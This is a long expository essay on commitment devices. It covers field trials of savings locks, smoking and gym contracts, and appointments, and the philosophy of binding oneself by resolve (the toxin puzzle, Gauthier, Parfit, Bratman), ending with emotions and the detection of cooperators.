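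*Restricting Temptations* compared locks with willpower in people too. Men chose between viewing a mildly appealing erotic image now and a more appealing one after a delay. In one condition, the first image remained available throughout the delay, so they had to resist it. In another, they could remove that option at the start. A further condition let them announce that they would wait, but did not bind them to do so. The men obtained the more appealing image more often when they could remove the temptation than when they had to resist it, and the more impulsive men benefited most.

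### How many people accept, and what it does for them

Adoption varies widely outside the laboratory. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) collected 33 studies in which people could accept a restriction or penalty free of charge and with no financial upside. Take-up ranged from under 10 per cent to 93 per cent. On average, 22 per cent of people accepted contracts with a penalty when they had to risk their own money, and 47 per cent did when the experimenters had supplied the money. Take-up of arrangements that removed options was 45 per cent overall.

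Demand for commitment falls when people have to pay for it, roughly as Laibson's model predicts. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) found that 59 per cent of their participants would commit to a work schedule when this was free, but substantially fewer would once it had a small price. Frank Schilbach's experiment with cycle-rickshaw drivers in India is an exception. Between 31 and 55 per cent of the drivers preferred a payment that depended on staying sober to the same payment with no conditions, and many still did when it meant giving up money.

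The best-known trial of a lock took place at a bank in the Philippines. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a special savings account. Clients who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account was taken up by 202 clients, or 28 per cent of those offered it. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients who received the offer than in the control group. This comparison includes the clients who declined, so the gap cannot simply reflect keener savers choosing to open an account.

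Many people want to give up an addiction, but far fewer accept a penalty for failing. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, cite polls in which 74 per cent of American smokers said they would like to stop, and estimates that only 4 to 7 per cent of attempts succeed. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), offered smokers in the Philippines a deposit contract. Smokers who signed up paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed.

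Only 11 per cent of the smokers who were offered the contract signed it. After six months, the smokers who received the offer were still 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test, and the difference persisted in a surprise test after a year. If the offer did not affect the people who declined it, the whole difference came from those who signed, and their chance of passing rose by about 27 points. A device can therefore work well for the people who adopt it but do little to reduce smoking in general, because few people adopt it.

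Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015), in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, found that paying workers at a large American company to use its gym raised attendance strongly, but the effect mostly faded when the payments stopped. Some workers could then stake their own money on continuing to go. Only 12 per cent did so, but the group offered this option still exercised more several years later.

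### Contracts that buyers break

A hard device can also leave its user worse off than having none. Bryan and his co-authors imagine a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. If she walks anyway, she loses both the money and the exercise. The contract may also keep her running when she should stop. She may have forgotten when she signed how much the last run hurt, and by mile seven she may be better able to judge whether to go on.

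The first of these failures is especially likely when an agent knows about its present bias but underestimates it. In the example with 6 on day 2 and 10 on day 3, suppose the agent can buy the lock for 1 or sign a free contract that imposes a penalty of 1 on day 3 if it takes the 6. Its true β is still 0.5, but what it does depends on the β it expects to have on day 2.

| β the agent expects | What it does on day 1 | What it does on day 2 | What it ends up with |
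|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | Buys the lock | Waits | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 0.58 | Signs the free contract | Takes the 6 and pays the penalty | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Above 0.6 | Nothing | Takes the 6 | 6 |

The agent in the middle row expects the 10 to be worth 5.8 to it on day 2, and the 6 to be worth 5.42 after the penalty, so it thinks the contract will hold. On day 2, the 10 is worth only 5 and the 6 is worth 5.5 even with the penalty, so the agent takes the 6 and incurs the penalty. It has a little self-knowledge but ends up worse off than an agent with none. A penalty above 2 would have kept it to the contract.

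Anett John's trial in the Philippines, *When Commitment Fails* (2020), suggests that this happens to real savers. *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022), by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, describes the design. A bank offered low- and middle-income clients a contract for saving towards a large expense such as school fees. Clients chose the total, the date, the weekly deposit and the penalty for falling behind. If a client fell more than two deposits behind, the bank closed the account, kept the penalty and returned the rest.

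About 27 per cent of the clients accepted the contract, and the group offered it saved considerably more on average than the group that was not. However, 55 per cent of those who accepted broke the contract and paid the penalty, typically one or two days' wages. Risk aversion and financial literacy did not predict who would default. IPA concludes that defaulters overestimated their self-control or underestimated how hard saving would be, and that people tended to choose penalties too small to make them keep the contract.

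The contract raised average savings, but some clients defaulted. A trial that reported only the average would have made the contract look like a plain success, because some clients saved a great deal. If a bank required larger penalties, some clients would still default and would lose more, including people who fell behind because of an emergency.

John also reviewed how often people in other studies kept their commitments, and IPA reports that often more than half failed. The exception was a trial by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan with data-entry workers in India. A worker could set herself a daily target and would earn only half the normal rate per unit if she missed it. Workers chose such a contract 36 per cent of the time and met their targets 97 per cent of the time. They seem to have set targets close to what they could already do, to stop themselves from going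 home early, and a standard that people already meet on good days is easier to keep than a new one is to reach.

These workers also faced the same decision repeatedly. Carrera and colleagues report that demand for the contract matched signs of present bias only after workers had some experience with it. A saver who signs one contract for one year's school fees has little chance to learn from such mistakes.

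### Deadlines and appointments

People sometimes set binding deadlines for themselves. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let students on an executive course choose binding deadlines for three papers, with a loss of marks for every day late. The students could hand in a paper early whatever deadline they chose, so setting an early deadline only added the risk of a penalty. Even so, 73 per cent set deadlines earlier than they had to.

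In a second experiment, Ariely and Wertenbroch paid people to proofread three texts. Those who had to meet evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own found fewer, and those with only a final deadline found the fewest. Self-set deadlines therefore helped, but people chose them less well than the experimenters did.

Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between financial penalties and a simpler alternative in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*. They randomly offered an appointment, a financial commitment or both to men in Malawi who were at high risk of HIV and might want a test. The financial commitment was a deposit that a man got back only if he came for the test. Appointments more than doubled the rate of testing. The financial commitment had a much smaller effect, and most men who took it lost their money.

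Making an appointment is free, so a present-biased person has no payment to put off. Having a set day also makes the test harder to postpone, and the appointment may help people remember it. The men who skipped their appointments lost no money, so the trial does not show that a stronger threat would have made them come.

### What the choice of a contract reveals

Economists have often taken people's demand for commitment contracts as proof that they know about their present bias. They reason that a person who trusts herself to go to the gym gains nothing from a contract that can only cost her money, so anyone who signs must expect to fail without it. Bryan and his co-authors warned that choosing a contract does not by itself reveal a person's motive. Carrera and her colleagues later tested the inference with a contract that nobody trying to overcome present bias should want.

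The researchers asked 1,248 members of a fitness centre in the American Midwest to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option is a commitment contract, since it pays no more than the first and can pay nothing, and 49 per cent chose it. The researchers also offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only for visiting 11 times or fewer, and 31 per cent chose the conditional payment.

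Some people may want to spend less time at the gym, but the same person should not want both a contract for more visits and a contract for fewer. At the 12-visit threshold, 43 per cent of those who took the contract for more visits also took the one for fewer. The figures were 47 per cent at the 8-visit threshold and 43 per cent at the 16-visit threshold. If the two choices at the 12-visit threshold had been unrelated, about 15 per cent of all participants would have taken both contracts, but about 21 per cent did. People who took one contract were therefore more likely to take the other.

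Carrera and colleagues attribute this largely to error and to a general readiness to accept offers. People find it hard to value an unfamiliar contract, and some may feel pressure to say yes or assume that the researchers would offer only something worthwhile. When few people want a contract, random errors in a yes-or-no choice raise take-up, because more people accept by mistake than refuse by mistake. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and one choice in ten is a mistake, 4.5 per cent will choose it because they want it and 9.5 per cent by mistake, for a total of 14 per cent.

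The researchers checked several other explanations. Excluding the few participants who failed tests of attention or understanding barely changed the results, so inattention was not the cause. People could also tell the two contracts apart, since those who expected to visit often thought they would probably meet the target for more visits and probably miss the one for fewer. People who expected to exceed the limit in the contract for fewer visits by two or even four visits were almost as likely to take it, so it did not appeal only to those who rarely went anyway and could earn the money easily.

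The study also measured people's wish to change without relying on contracts. Suppose a woman expects to visit eight times and is offered $1 more per visit. The raise should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay $10 for it, the extra $2 is what she would pay for the push to exercise more. The average premium was positive and implied that participants valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 or more, so they were somewhat aware of their present bias. But those with a larger premium were only slightly more likely to take a contract, and the link was no stronger among people who chose "more" and refused "fewer".

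To test the effect of self-knowledge, the researchers gave a random half of the participants information about their own behaviour. In the version that worked, they showed participants a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks, asked them to estimate their weekly average, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. People who saw this made more realistic forecasts, their premium rose, and their demand for contracts to exercise more fell by 8 percentage points, from a base of 52 per cent.

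This fall makes sense if the people who learned about themselves also learned that they might well miss the target and lose the $80. Whether someone accepts a contract is therefore poor evidence of whether she knows her own weakness. She may refuse because she is naive, because she expects the contract to fail, or because, like the person in Laibson's model, she needs the flexibility.

Without any incentive, people forecast 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues estimated from the gap between forecasts and visits that the average participant had a β of 0.55 but expected one of 0.84. Someone with those β values would see no need for a lock in the example with 6 and 10. She would expect to value the 10 at 8.4 on day 2 and wait for it, but when day 2 came she would value it at 5.5 and take the 6.

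The contracts changed behaviour, but no more among people who had wanted one than among those who had not. When the researchers gave the 12-visit contract to a random group, people who had wanted it made 3.5 more visits and people who had not wanted it made 4 more. Of the participants who had wanted it, 35 per cent missed the target and did not receive the $80.

Using a model of these choices, the researchers estimated that taking the 12-visit contract left people worse off by the equivalent of $18.69 each on average, after allowing for the benefits of exercise. Paying every member $1.90 per visit would have raised overall attendance by the same amount, with a greater gain in health and less effort. These estimates assume that people's long-run preferences are the right measure of their welfare, the same disputed assumption used to justify giving the earlier self authority over the later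 one.

Participants may have chosen carelessly because they were giving up money they did not yet have. Larger stakes could make people think harder, though Carrera and colleagues point out that their sample was unusually good with numbers. Findings from other studies differ on who wants to be bound. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that present-biased people were more likely to commit, but only 33 per cent of participants were present-biased, judging by their choices about when to work, while 59 per cent took the commitment. In the Philippine bank trial, the link appeared only among women, and only when the survey questions concerned money rather than rice or ice cream. John found that present-biased clients were less likely to sign.

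Signing the 12-visit contract early did not make members act early either. Their attendance changed most towards the end of the four weeks, when they were running out of days to reach the target. A payment for each visit gives people the same incentive to go every day, whereas a single target at the end of the month lets a present-biased person put off starting until next week.

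## Can a rational agent bind itself by resolving to act?

Locks and penalties take money, effort or other people's help to set up, so people put them off. If a rational agent could bind itself just by deciding, it could do so at any time before the reliance point, with no money or outside help and almost no effort.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire. Suppose he makes it to a woman and shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she has every reason to trust will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. It will be in her account hours before she is due to drink,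 and she is free to change her mind after it arrives.

She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, but at first she hopes to avoid the illness by intending tonight to drink the toxin and changing her mind in the morning. However, someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend to drink. So she considers really drinking it, but then sees that by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking cannot change that.

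Her son suggests that she bind herself from outside. She could promise to drink to someone who would never release her, sign a contract to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she does not drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she fails. Each of these would give her a reason to drink tomorrow, but the billionaire's contract excludes outside incentives, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. As midnight approaches, all she can do is grit her teeth and mutter that she will drink.

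The midnight scan is the reliance point and the afternoon is the choice point. The argument that she will fail runs as follows:

1. A rational agent cannot intend to do something if she knows that, when the time comes, she will have no reason to do it and good reason not to.
2. Tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and the illness will be a good reason not to.
3. She knows this tonight.
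4. So she cannot form the intention tonight, and she does not get the million.

Kavka defends the first premise by comparing intention with belief. People can't believe something just because they would be rewarded for believing it, since beliefs depend on evidence. Similarly, he argues, an intention depends on reasons for the act, not on a reward for having the intention. If intentions were commands that people give themselves, she could give the command at midnight. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, draws the weaker conclusion that it is irrational to intend what you know it will be irrational to do. Philosophers call a principle that ties the rationality of an intention to that of the act a *linking principle*.

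According to Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers accept that an ordinary rational agent cannot form the intention to drink the toxin, but they disagree about what stops her. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the main philosophers who think she can form it.

The same argument applies to the trust game. The agent knows that it will gain by defecting, so it cannot sincerely intend to keep its word, and a partner who can recognise insincerity will refuse the deal. Unlike the woman with the toxin, though, the agent is allowed to arrange a fine for defecting.

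### Resolute choice and the separability objection

McClennen rejects the second premise. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he argues that an agent can have reason to carry out a plan because it was the best plan available when the agent adopted it. His argument is pragmatic. In the trust game, a resolute agent gets 10 and a sophisticated agent with no means of binding itself gets 0. With the toxin, the resolute agent gets a million and is ill for a day, while the sophisticated agent gets nothing. Both agents rank the outcomes the same way, so the resolute agent does better even by the sophisticated agent's standards.

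The usual objection appeals to *separability*, the principle that only present and future consequences should count in a choice. If another woman inherits a million and finds a vial of the same toxin on her table, she obviously should not drink it. From that afternoon on, the woman who won the billionaire's million has the same options with the same consequences, so according to the objection she should not drink either.

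A resolute chooser can answer that she would not have the million if she reasoned like that, but the objector can agree and point out that she has it now. Backward induction also relies on separability, since it determines the last choice in a game regardless of how the players got there. Resolute choice therefore requires giving up separability, which most of game theory assumes.

Defenders of separability can also blame the loss on the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, for example, say that Eve gets into trouble with the infinitely divided apple because she cannot bind herself. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham argues that the principle is false. If he is right, the lost million may be evidence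 against the theory that the woman follows.

Greater willpower would not help her while she follows that theory because, as Meacham points out, she would violate the theory by carrying out a plan it forbids. Willpower would earn her the million only if drinking were rational.

### Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, tries to show that a rational agent can bind itself by resolving to act. He starts from two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but the one whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he will have no reason to return the help he gets. His neighbour knows this, so both harvest alone. This is a trust game.

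According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier accepts a linking principle that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect it to be rational to do it. Gauthier therefore has to show that returning help one has received is itself rational. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes when it deliberates in that way, counting both the effects of the acts it chooses and the options it gains. An agent that always does what is best from now on can never sincerely promise to return a favour, so it misses out on the help with its harvest that an agent who deliberates differently can get by promising.

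He makes this precise with the idea of *intentional compatibility*. An act is intentionally compatible with what the agent did earlier if the agent could have done those earlier things while intending the act. Someone can buy a plane ticket while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is compatible with having bought it. Nobody can sincerely promise to help while intending not to, so refusing is incompatible with having sincerely promised.

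At the choice point, the agent works out the best result it can get from acts compatible with its commitment. It compares this with what it would have expected if it had never committed. If the result is at least as good, the agent keeps the commitment. Otherwise it does whatever is best from that point on.

| Case | Keeps the commitment | Had never committed | Breaks it now | Gauthier's verdict |
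|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | A million and a day's illness | Nothing | A million | Drink |
| Trust game | 10 | 0 | 13 | Keep its word |
| Trust game, in the rare emergency | −300 | 0 | 13 | Break its word |

Gauthier rules out the temptation of the extra 3 by leaving the outcome of breaking the commitment out of the comparison. That outcome matters only if the commitment fails the test.

An agent that reasons in this way does not need a penalty to handle emergencies. If the chance of an emergency is 5 per cent, its expected payoff in the trust game is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 13 = 10.15, compared with 9.9 when it relied on a penalty of 5. The partner still expects to gain 4.5, so it has reason to trust the agent if it can see how the agent reasons.

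Under the test, an agent must still keep some commitments it regrets. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If the item is worth more than $100 to the buyer, he is still better off than with no deal, so he should pay. If he felt free to back out whenever he could have got a better price, sellers would have no reason to rely on his offers.

Risk causes a further problem. In one of Gauthier's examples, an agent that receives help and returns it gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Without a deal it gets 5. An unconditional promise to return the help has an expected value of 6.4, so the agent would like to make one. But if it is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves it 5 worse off than if it had made no deal, so under the test it may break the promise. The partner gets 10 if the agent returns the help, 0 if it does not, and 9 without a deal. The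 partner can see that a promise with this exception has an expected value of only 8 for it, so it refuses the deal.

Gauthier's solution is to commit to a policy instead of a single promise. Each lucky deal leaves the agent 3 better off and each unlucky one leaves it 5 worse off, so two lucky deals outweigh one unlucky one. An agent that makes many such deals can keep its word in an unlucky one and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. An agent that expects to make only one deal cannot use this solution.

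Gauthier also compares resolve with a physical device. Suppose the donor would accept it as proof of intention if the woman spent the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. A million would be worth a wretched night and a day's illness. Surely, Gauthier argues, it is also rational for her to make up her mind to drink the toxin and spend the night in her own bed. His imagined opponent replies that making up her mind would be rational if she could do it, but that drinking would still be irrational. Gauthier answers that a rational agent would then have to outwit her own rationality to do well.

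Convincing her that drinking is rational may not be enough to get her the million. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) points out that we must also assume she can intend to drink if it is rational for her to do so.

### Why threats are harder to carry out than promises

A threat also needs resolve, but carrying it out harms both sides. Gauthier imagines two farms on the same lane. The neighbour at the far end plans to stop helping to maintain the stretch that both use, because he knows the nearer farmer needs it and will do the work alone if he has to. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane decay if the neighbour stops. If the neighbour believes him, both go on sharing the work.

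Suppose the neighbour stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave the farmer with no usable lane, which he likes less than what he would have had if he had never made the threat, a lane he maintained alone. The threat fails Gauthier's test, so he cannot rationally carry it out, and because he knows this he cannot sincerely make it. By the time an agent has to keep a promise, it has already received what it wanted, whereas it has to carry out a threat only after failing to get what it wanted.

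In earlier work on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier held that an agent should carry out a failed threat if it had been rational to make it. By 1994 he had changed his mind. When a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was a mistake, and an agent that carries it out anyway ignores this.

Gauthier still allows for policies of threatening. A firm may gain so much from a reputation for answering price cuts that it remains better off overall even after a ruinous price war. But no policy could make up for having to carry out what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the agent itself. A rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat, however small the chance that it will fail. Gauthier admits that there may be situations in which only an apocalyptic threat would save the agent.

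### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit agrees with Gauthier that becoming a person who keeps promises can be in someone's interest. But in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he denies that this makes it rational to keep a promise when doing so leaves the person worse off. He thinks it can be rational for someone to give himself a disposition and irrational to act on it.

Parfit's example, which he calls Schelling's Case, involves a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit finds it very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was. Gauthier had replied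 that the crazy acts help by convincing the robber that the man is insane. Parfit therefore stipulates that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows its effects, so the acts do no good.

The case counts against Gauthier's earlier theory, under which an act is rational if it comes from a beneficial disposition. It is less damaging to *Assure and Threaten*, which Parfit did not set out to answer. The man could have taken the drug while intending to leave his manuscripts alone, so he did not commit himself to burning them.

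Another of Parfit's cases does seem to count against both theories. A man on a desert island makes himself disposed to ignore all threats so that his companion cannot enslave him, and this disposition once saved his life. One day the companion threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so he would lose only the coconut by giving in. If he adopted his disposition as a policy, refusing seems to pass Gauthier's test, because without the policy he would have died earlier. Yet if he refuses now, he will die. Parfit asks why he should stay faithful to a disposition merely because it once saved him. One could also ask why the woman with the toxin should stay faithful to her intention merely because it earned her the million.

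Parfit grants that loyalty to a past commitment has more appeal when the commitment is a promise. But he thinks Gauthier shows, at most, that being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating. By the time someone can break a promise secretly and quickly, being trustworthy may no longer benefit them, and they would do better to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to defect.

Parfit also doesn't think that Gauthier can defend his theory by showing that people who believe it do better. A demon could reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. That would give them a reason to acquire the belief, but it would not be evidence that the belief is true. Gauthier replies in *Assure and Threaten* that beliefs have a standard outside our reasoning, namely truth, while individual acts have no comparable standard. He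 holds that an act is rational because a good way of deliberating selects it. The success of people who deliberate his way will not persuade someone who thinks that the consequences still open when the agent chooses determine which act is rational.

If Gauthier is right, an agent can commit itself simply by deciding to act, but if Parfit is right, it may have to use drugs, hypnosis or some other indirect method to become disposed to do what it regards as irrational. The toxin contract forbids such methods. Parfit adds that people might also need an indirect method to adopt Gauthier's theory for its benefits, because they cannot easily believe something merely because believing it would benefit them.

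### Plans that protect against bad judgement

Michael Bratman gives a different reason for sticking to a decision. People have limited time and reasoning ability, and they have to coordinate with others and with their own later actions, so they settle the main points in advance and leave the details open. Someone who plans to attend a conference no longer considers meetings on the same day and only has to work out how to get there. As Verbeek explains, plans help in this way only if people do not keep reconsidering them without new information.

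Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues that people usually stick to their plans out of habit, and that we should judge such habits largely by their consequences. He limits the argument to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, which means obeying a generally useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. Drinking the toxin looks like a clear case of rule worship.

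In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman adds a *no-regret condition*. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), the condition is that the agent will be glad when the plan is over if it stuck to its resolution, and will regret it if it did not. Verbeek's office worker outside the bar meets this condition if he expects to be glad the next morning if he went home and sorry if he did not.

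The woman with the toxin meets neither part of Bratman's condition. If she drinks, she will have been ill for a day and gained nothing, and if she does not, she will be glad. The agent in the trust game also fails it, because the agent will be happier with 13 than with 10. The condition therefore supports resolve against temptation, but it does not help an agent that needs someone else to trust it.

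*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and argues that commitment depends on trust in oneself. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) asks why the self that acts should not simply make the final decision. He answers that people who commit themselves expect their later selves to be "swept along" by understanding their lives as a story.

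In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Richard Holton starts from the fact that temptation often changes people's judgement. A smoker who gives in may sincerely believe then that one more cigarette is best. Holton defines a resolution as an intention to act together with a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first. He argues that it can be rational to avoid reconsidering a resolution, even if one would abandon it on reconsidering.

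Resolving to drink may not get the woman her million, because her judgement isn't clouded and so she lacks the smoker's reason for not thinking again. If she expects to think again tomorrow, she also expects not to drink. She could form the intention if she were someone who never reopens a decision, but then she would be bound by a habit she acquired long before the offer. Kavka similarly allows that a promise to herself might work if she were one of those "strange people" who never release themselves from one. The habit would also work in the trust game if the partner knew about it.

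Holton's account also faces an objection about temptation. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first, so adding it achieves little. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that even separate reasons for the second intention will not be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that the smoker should attend to her disagreement with her own earlier judgement, which gives her grounds to doubt what she thinks now. The agent in the trust game has no such disagreement, since it knew all along that 13 is more than 10.

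A more general worry, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*, is that a decision cannot create a reason out of nothing. If it could, people could give themselves reasons to do anything just by deciding to do it. Verbeek discusses two ways around this. John Broome holds that a decision creates no new reason, but that anyone who has made one must either carry it out or give it up. The woman can meet this requirement by giving up her intention as soon as the money arrives. Govert den Hartogh compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders, which a patient should follow when the doctor is better placed to judge. But the woman is no better placed to judge at midnight than she will be the next afternoon.

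Verbeek concludes that decisions sometimes create reasons. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, and decides to give it to Peter if a coin lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. When it lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, but it would not if she had made the opposite plan. This shows that a decision can settle a tie. The woman facing a day's illness needs her decision to outweigh that illness, which is harder.

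### What is left for devices to do

Andreou examines two kinds of argument for resoluteness, one about not reconsidering and the other about beneficial ways of deliberating. If either kind succeeds, precommitment may be what she calls "a needlessly roundabout route", and precommitment devices may be needed only to make up for irrational irresoluteness.

She also suggests that the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating may be too simple. She argues that the verdicts agree if we judge both as wholes or both step by step. In the toxin case, intending to drink and then drinking is better as a whole than doing neither. Judged step by step, it is best to have the intention at midnight and not to drink in the afternoon. The conflict comes from judging the policy as a whole but the drinking on its own.

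Even if Andreou is right about rational agents, many people need help keeping their resolutions. Smokers and savers who break theirs do not become resolute by learning that it would be rational to be so. Verbeek advises people to decide in advance if they expect their judgement to be clouded, and to use an outside device if they expect to be unable to act on the decision.

In the trust game, resolve would save the agent little, because a fine that deters defection is never levied. Resolve saves more when the device itself is unpleasant, like the night on the couch, or when keeping the commitment in an emergency would be disastrous. It helps least with threats that fail Gauthier's test. To make such a threat, an agent would need a mechanism that removes its choice about whether to carry it out.

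A partner cannot inspect a resolution as it can inspect a contract. Gauthier assumes that the agent is a poor deceiver and that its partner is a good judge of sincerity. Parfit points out that an agent that could deceive its partner would do even better by seeming trustworthy and then defecting. A partner that cannot tell whether an agent is sincere has reason to ask for a deposit, even from one that intends to keep its word.

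## Do promises, emotions and if-then plans bind people?

People make many deals without asking for a deposit, relying on a promise or on their sense of what the other person is like. Philosophers dispute whether it is rational to keep a promise when breaking it would leave you better off, but experiments can measure how often people keep such promises and how well others can predict whether they will.

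### Guilt and anger as commitment devices

The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can bind people when calculation would lead them to defect. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) gives the example of blushing, which may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, although a reputation as a blusher is a great advantage to someone who needs others to trust her. He developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) summarises Frank's view that guilt restrains people from cheating when a dispassionate calculation favours it, and that anger drives them to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

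Suppose defecting in the trust game makes the agent feel guilt that lowers its payoff by 4. The guilt deters it just as a fine of 4 would, except that nobody else has to detect the breach, because the agent always knows what it has done.

The partner's anger can also bind the agent. Suppose a betrayed partner can give up 1 to make the agent lose 4. A calculating partner would not do so, since revenge will not recover the 5 it has lost. An angry partner would, and an agent that expects this also expects only 9 from defecting. Anger can therefore make credible the kind of threat that fails Gauthier's test.

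An agent prone to guilt gets its 10 only if the partner can tell in advance that it is prone to guilt. The signs must also be hard to fake, or defectors would copy them. Frank argues that the emotion that makes people behave honestly also produces expressions they cannot fully control. *Are there nonverbal cues to commitment?* offers some support, reporting that altruists showed more involuntary facial expressions, such as contractions of the muscle around the eye, than non-altruists did.

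In Ethical Systems' interview *Featured Collaborator for January*, Frank asks people to imagine losing an envelope at a crowded concert, with $10,000 in cash inside and their name and address on it. Most can think of someone outside the family, usually a longtime friend, who they feel certain would return it. They have no direct evidence, because nobody would know if the friend had kept such an envelope. Frank infers that people think they can judge character. If they are right, honest people can prosper even though they pass up chances to cheat, because employers want them for positions of trust.

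### How well must partners read people?

Suppose half of all agents are trustworthy, and partners read each agent's disposition correctly with probability a. An agent that seems trustworthy then really is trustworthy with probability a, so a partner should trust it if a is above one half. A trustworthy agent wins trust with probability a and earns 10a on average. An untrustworthy one passes as trustworthy with probability 1 − a and earns 13(1 − a). Trustworthiness pays when

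10a > 13(1 − a),

which means that a must be above 13/23, or about 0.57. If a is 0.7, the trustworthy earn 7 and the untrustworthy 3.9.

The result also depends on how common trustworthy agents are. If a is 0.7 and more than 70 per cent of agents are trustworthy, an agent that seems untrustworthy is more likely to be a trustworthy one that has been misjudged. Partners should then trust everyone, and untrustworthy agents earn 13 while trustworthy ones earn 10. If fewer than 30 per cent are trustworthy, partners should trust nobody, and everyone earns 0. Trustworthy agents earn more only between these limits. If whichever disposition earns more becomes more common, the trustworthy share rises until it reaches about 70 per cent, because above that level partners stop being selective and untrustworthy agents earn more.

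Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, describe a related problem with Frank's theory. If honest people can give a signal easily, any mutation that lets defectors give it just as easily should spread. They suggest that an endless arms race between deceivers and sceptical partners could still keep cooperation frequent and exploitation occasional.

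### Can people predict who will cooperate?

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan carried out the classic test in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put 99 students who did not know one another into groups of three and let each group talk for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two in their group. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors got $1 each, but if only one player defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The students could make promises, but nothing enforced them. The students still predicted each other's decisions better than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative.

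Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more experiments of this kind. Players predicted each other's choices better than chance in two of them but not in the third, which had the largest groups. The researchers then pooled all six known studies, leaving out players who had announced that they would defect. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the other player went on to cooperate as when that player defected (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

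If partners misjudge trustworthy and untrustworthy agents equally often, an accuracy of a corresponds to an odds ratio of (a/(1 − a))². The trust game's threshold accuracy of 13/23 is then equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.69, and the pooled odds ratio of 2.19 is equivalent to an accuracy of about 60 per cent. The best estimate is therefore high enough for an agent to do better by being honest, but the lower end of the interval, about 54 per cent, is not.

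However, Sparks and colleagues found that players predicted cooperation too often. If partners trust 85 per cent of trustworthy agents, the same odds ratio means they also trust about 72 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so trustworthy agents earn 8.5 and untrustworthy ones 9.4. Partners can therefore judge people better than chance and still be so trusting that dishonesty earns more than honesty.

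Accuracy also depends on how much people can observe. *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?* reviews the evidence and concludes that people have a small but real ability to detect cooperators after talking to them or watching them on video, and that this is harder from pictures.

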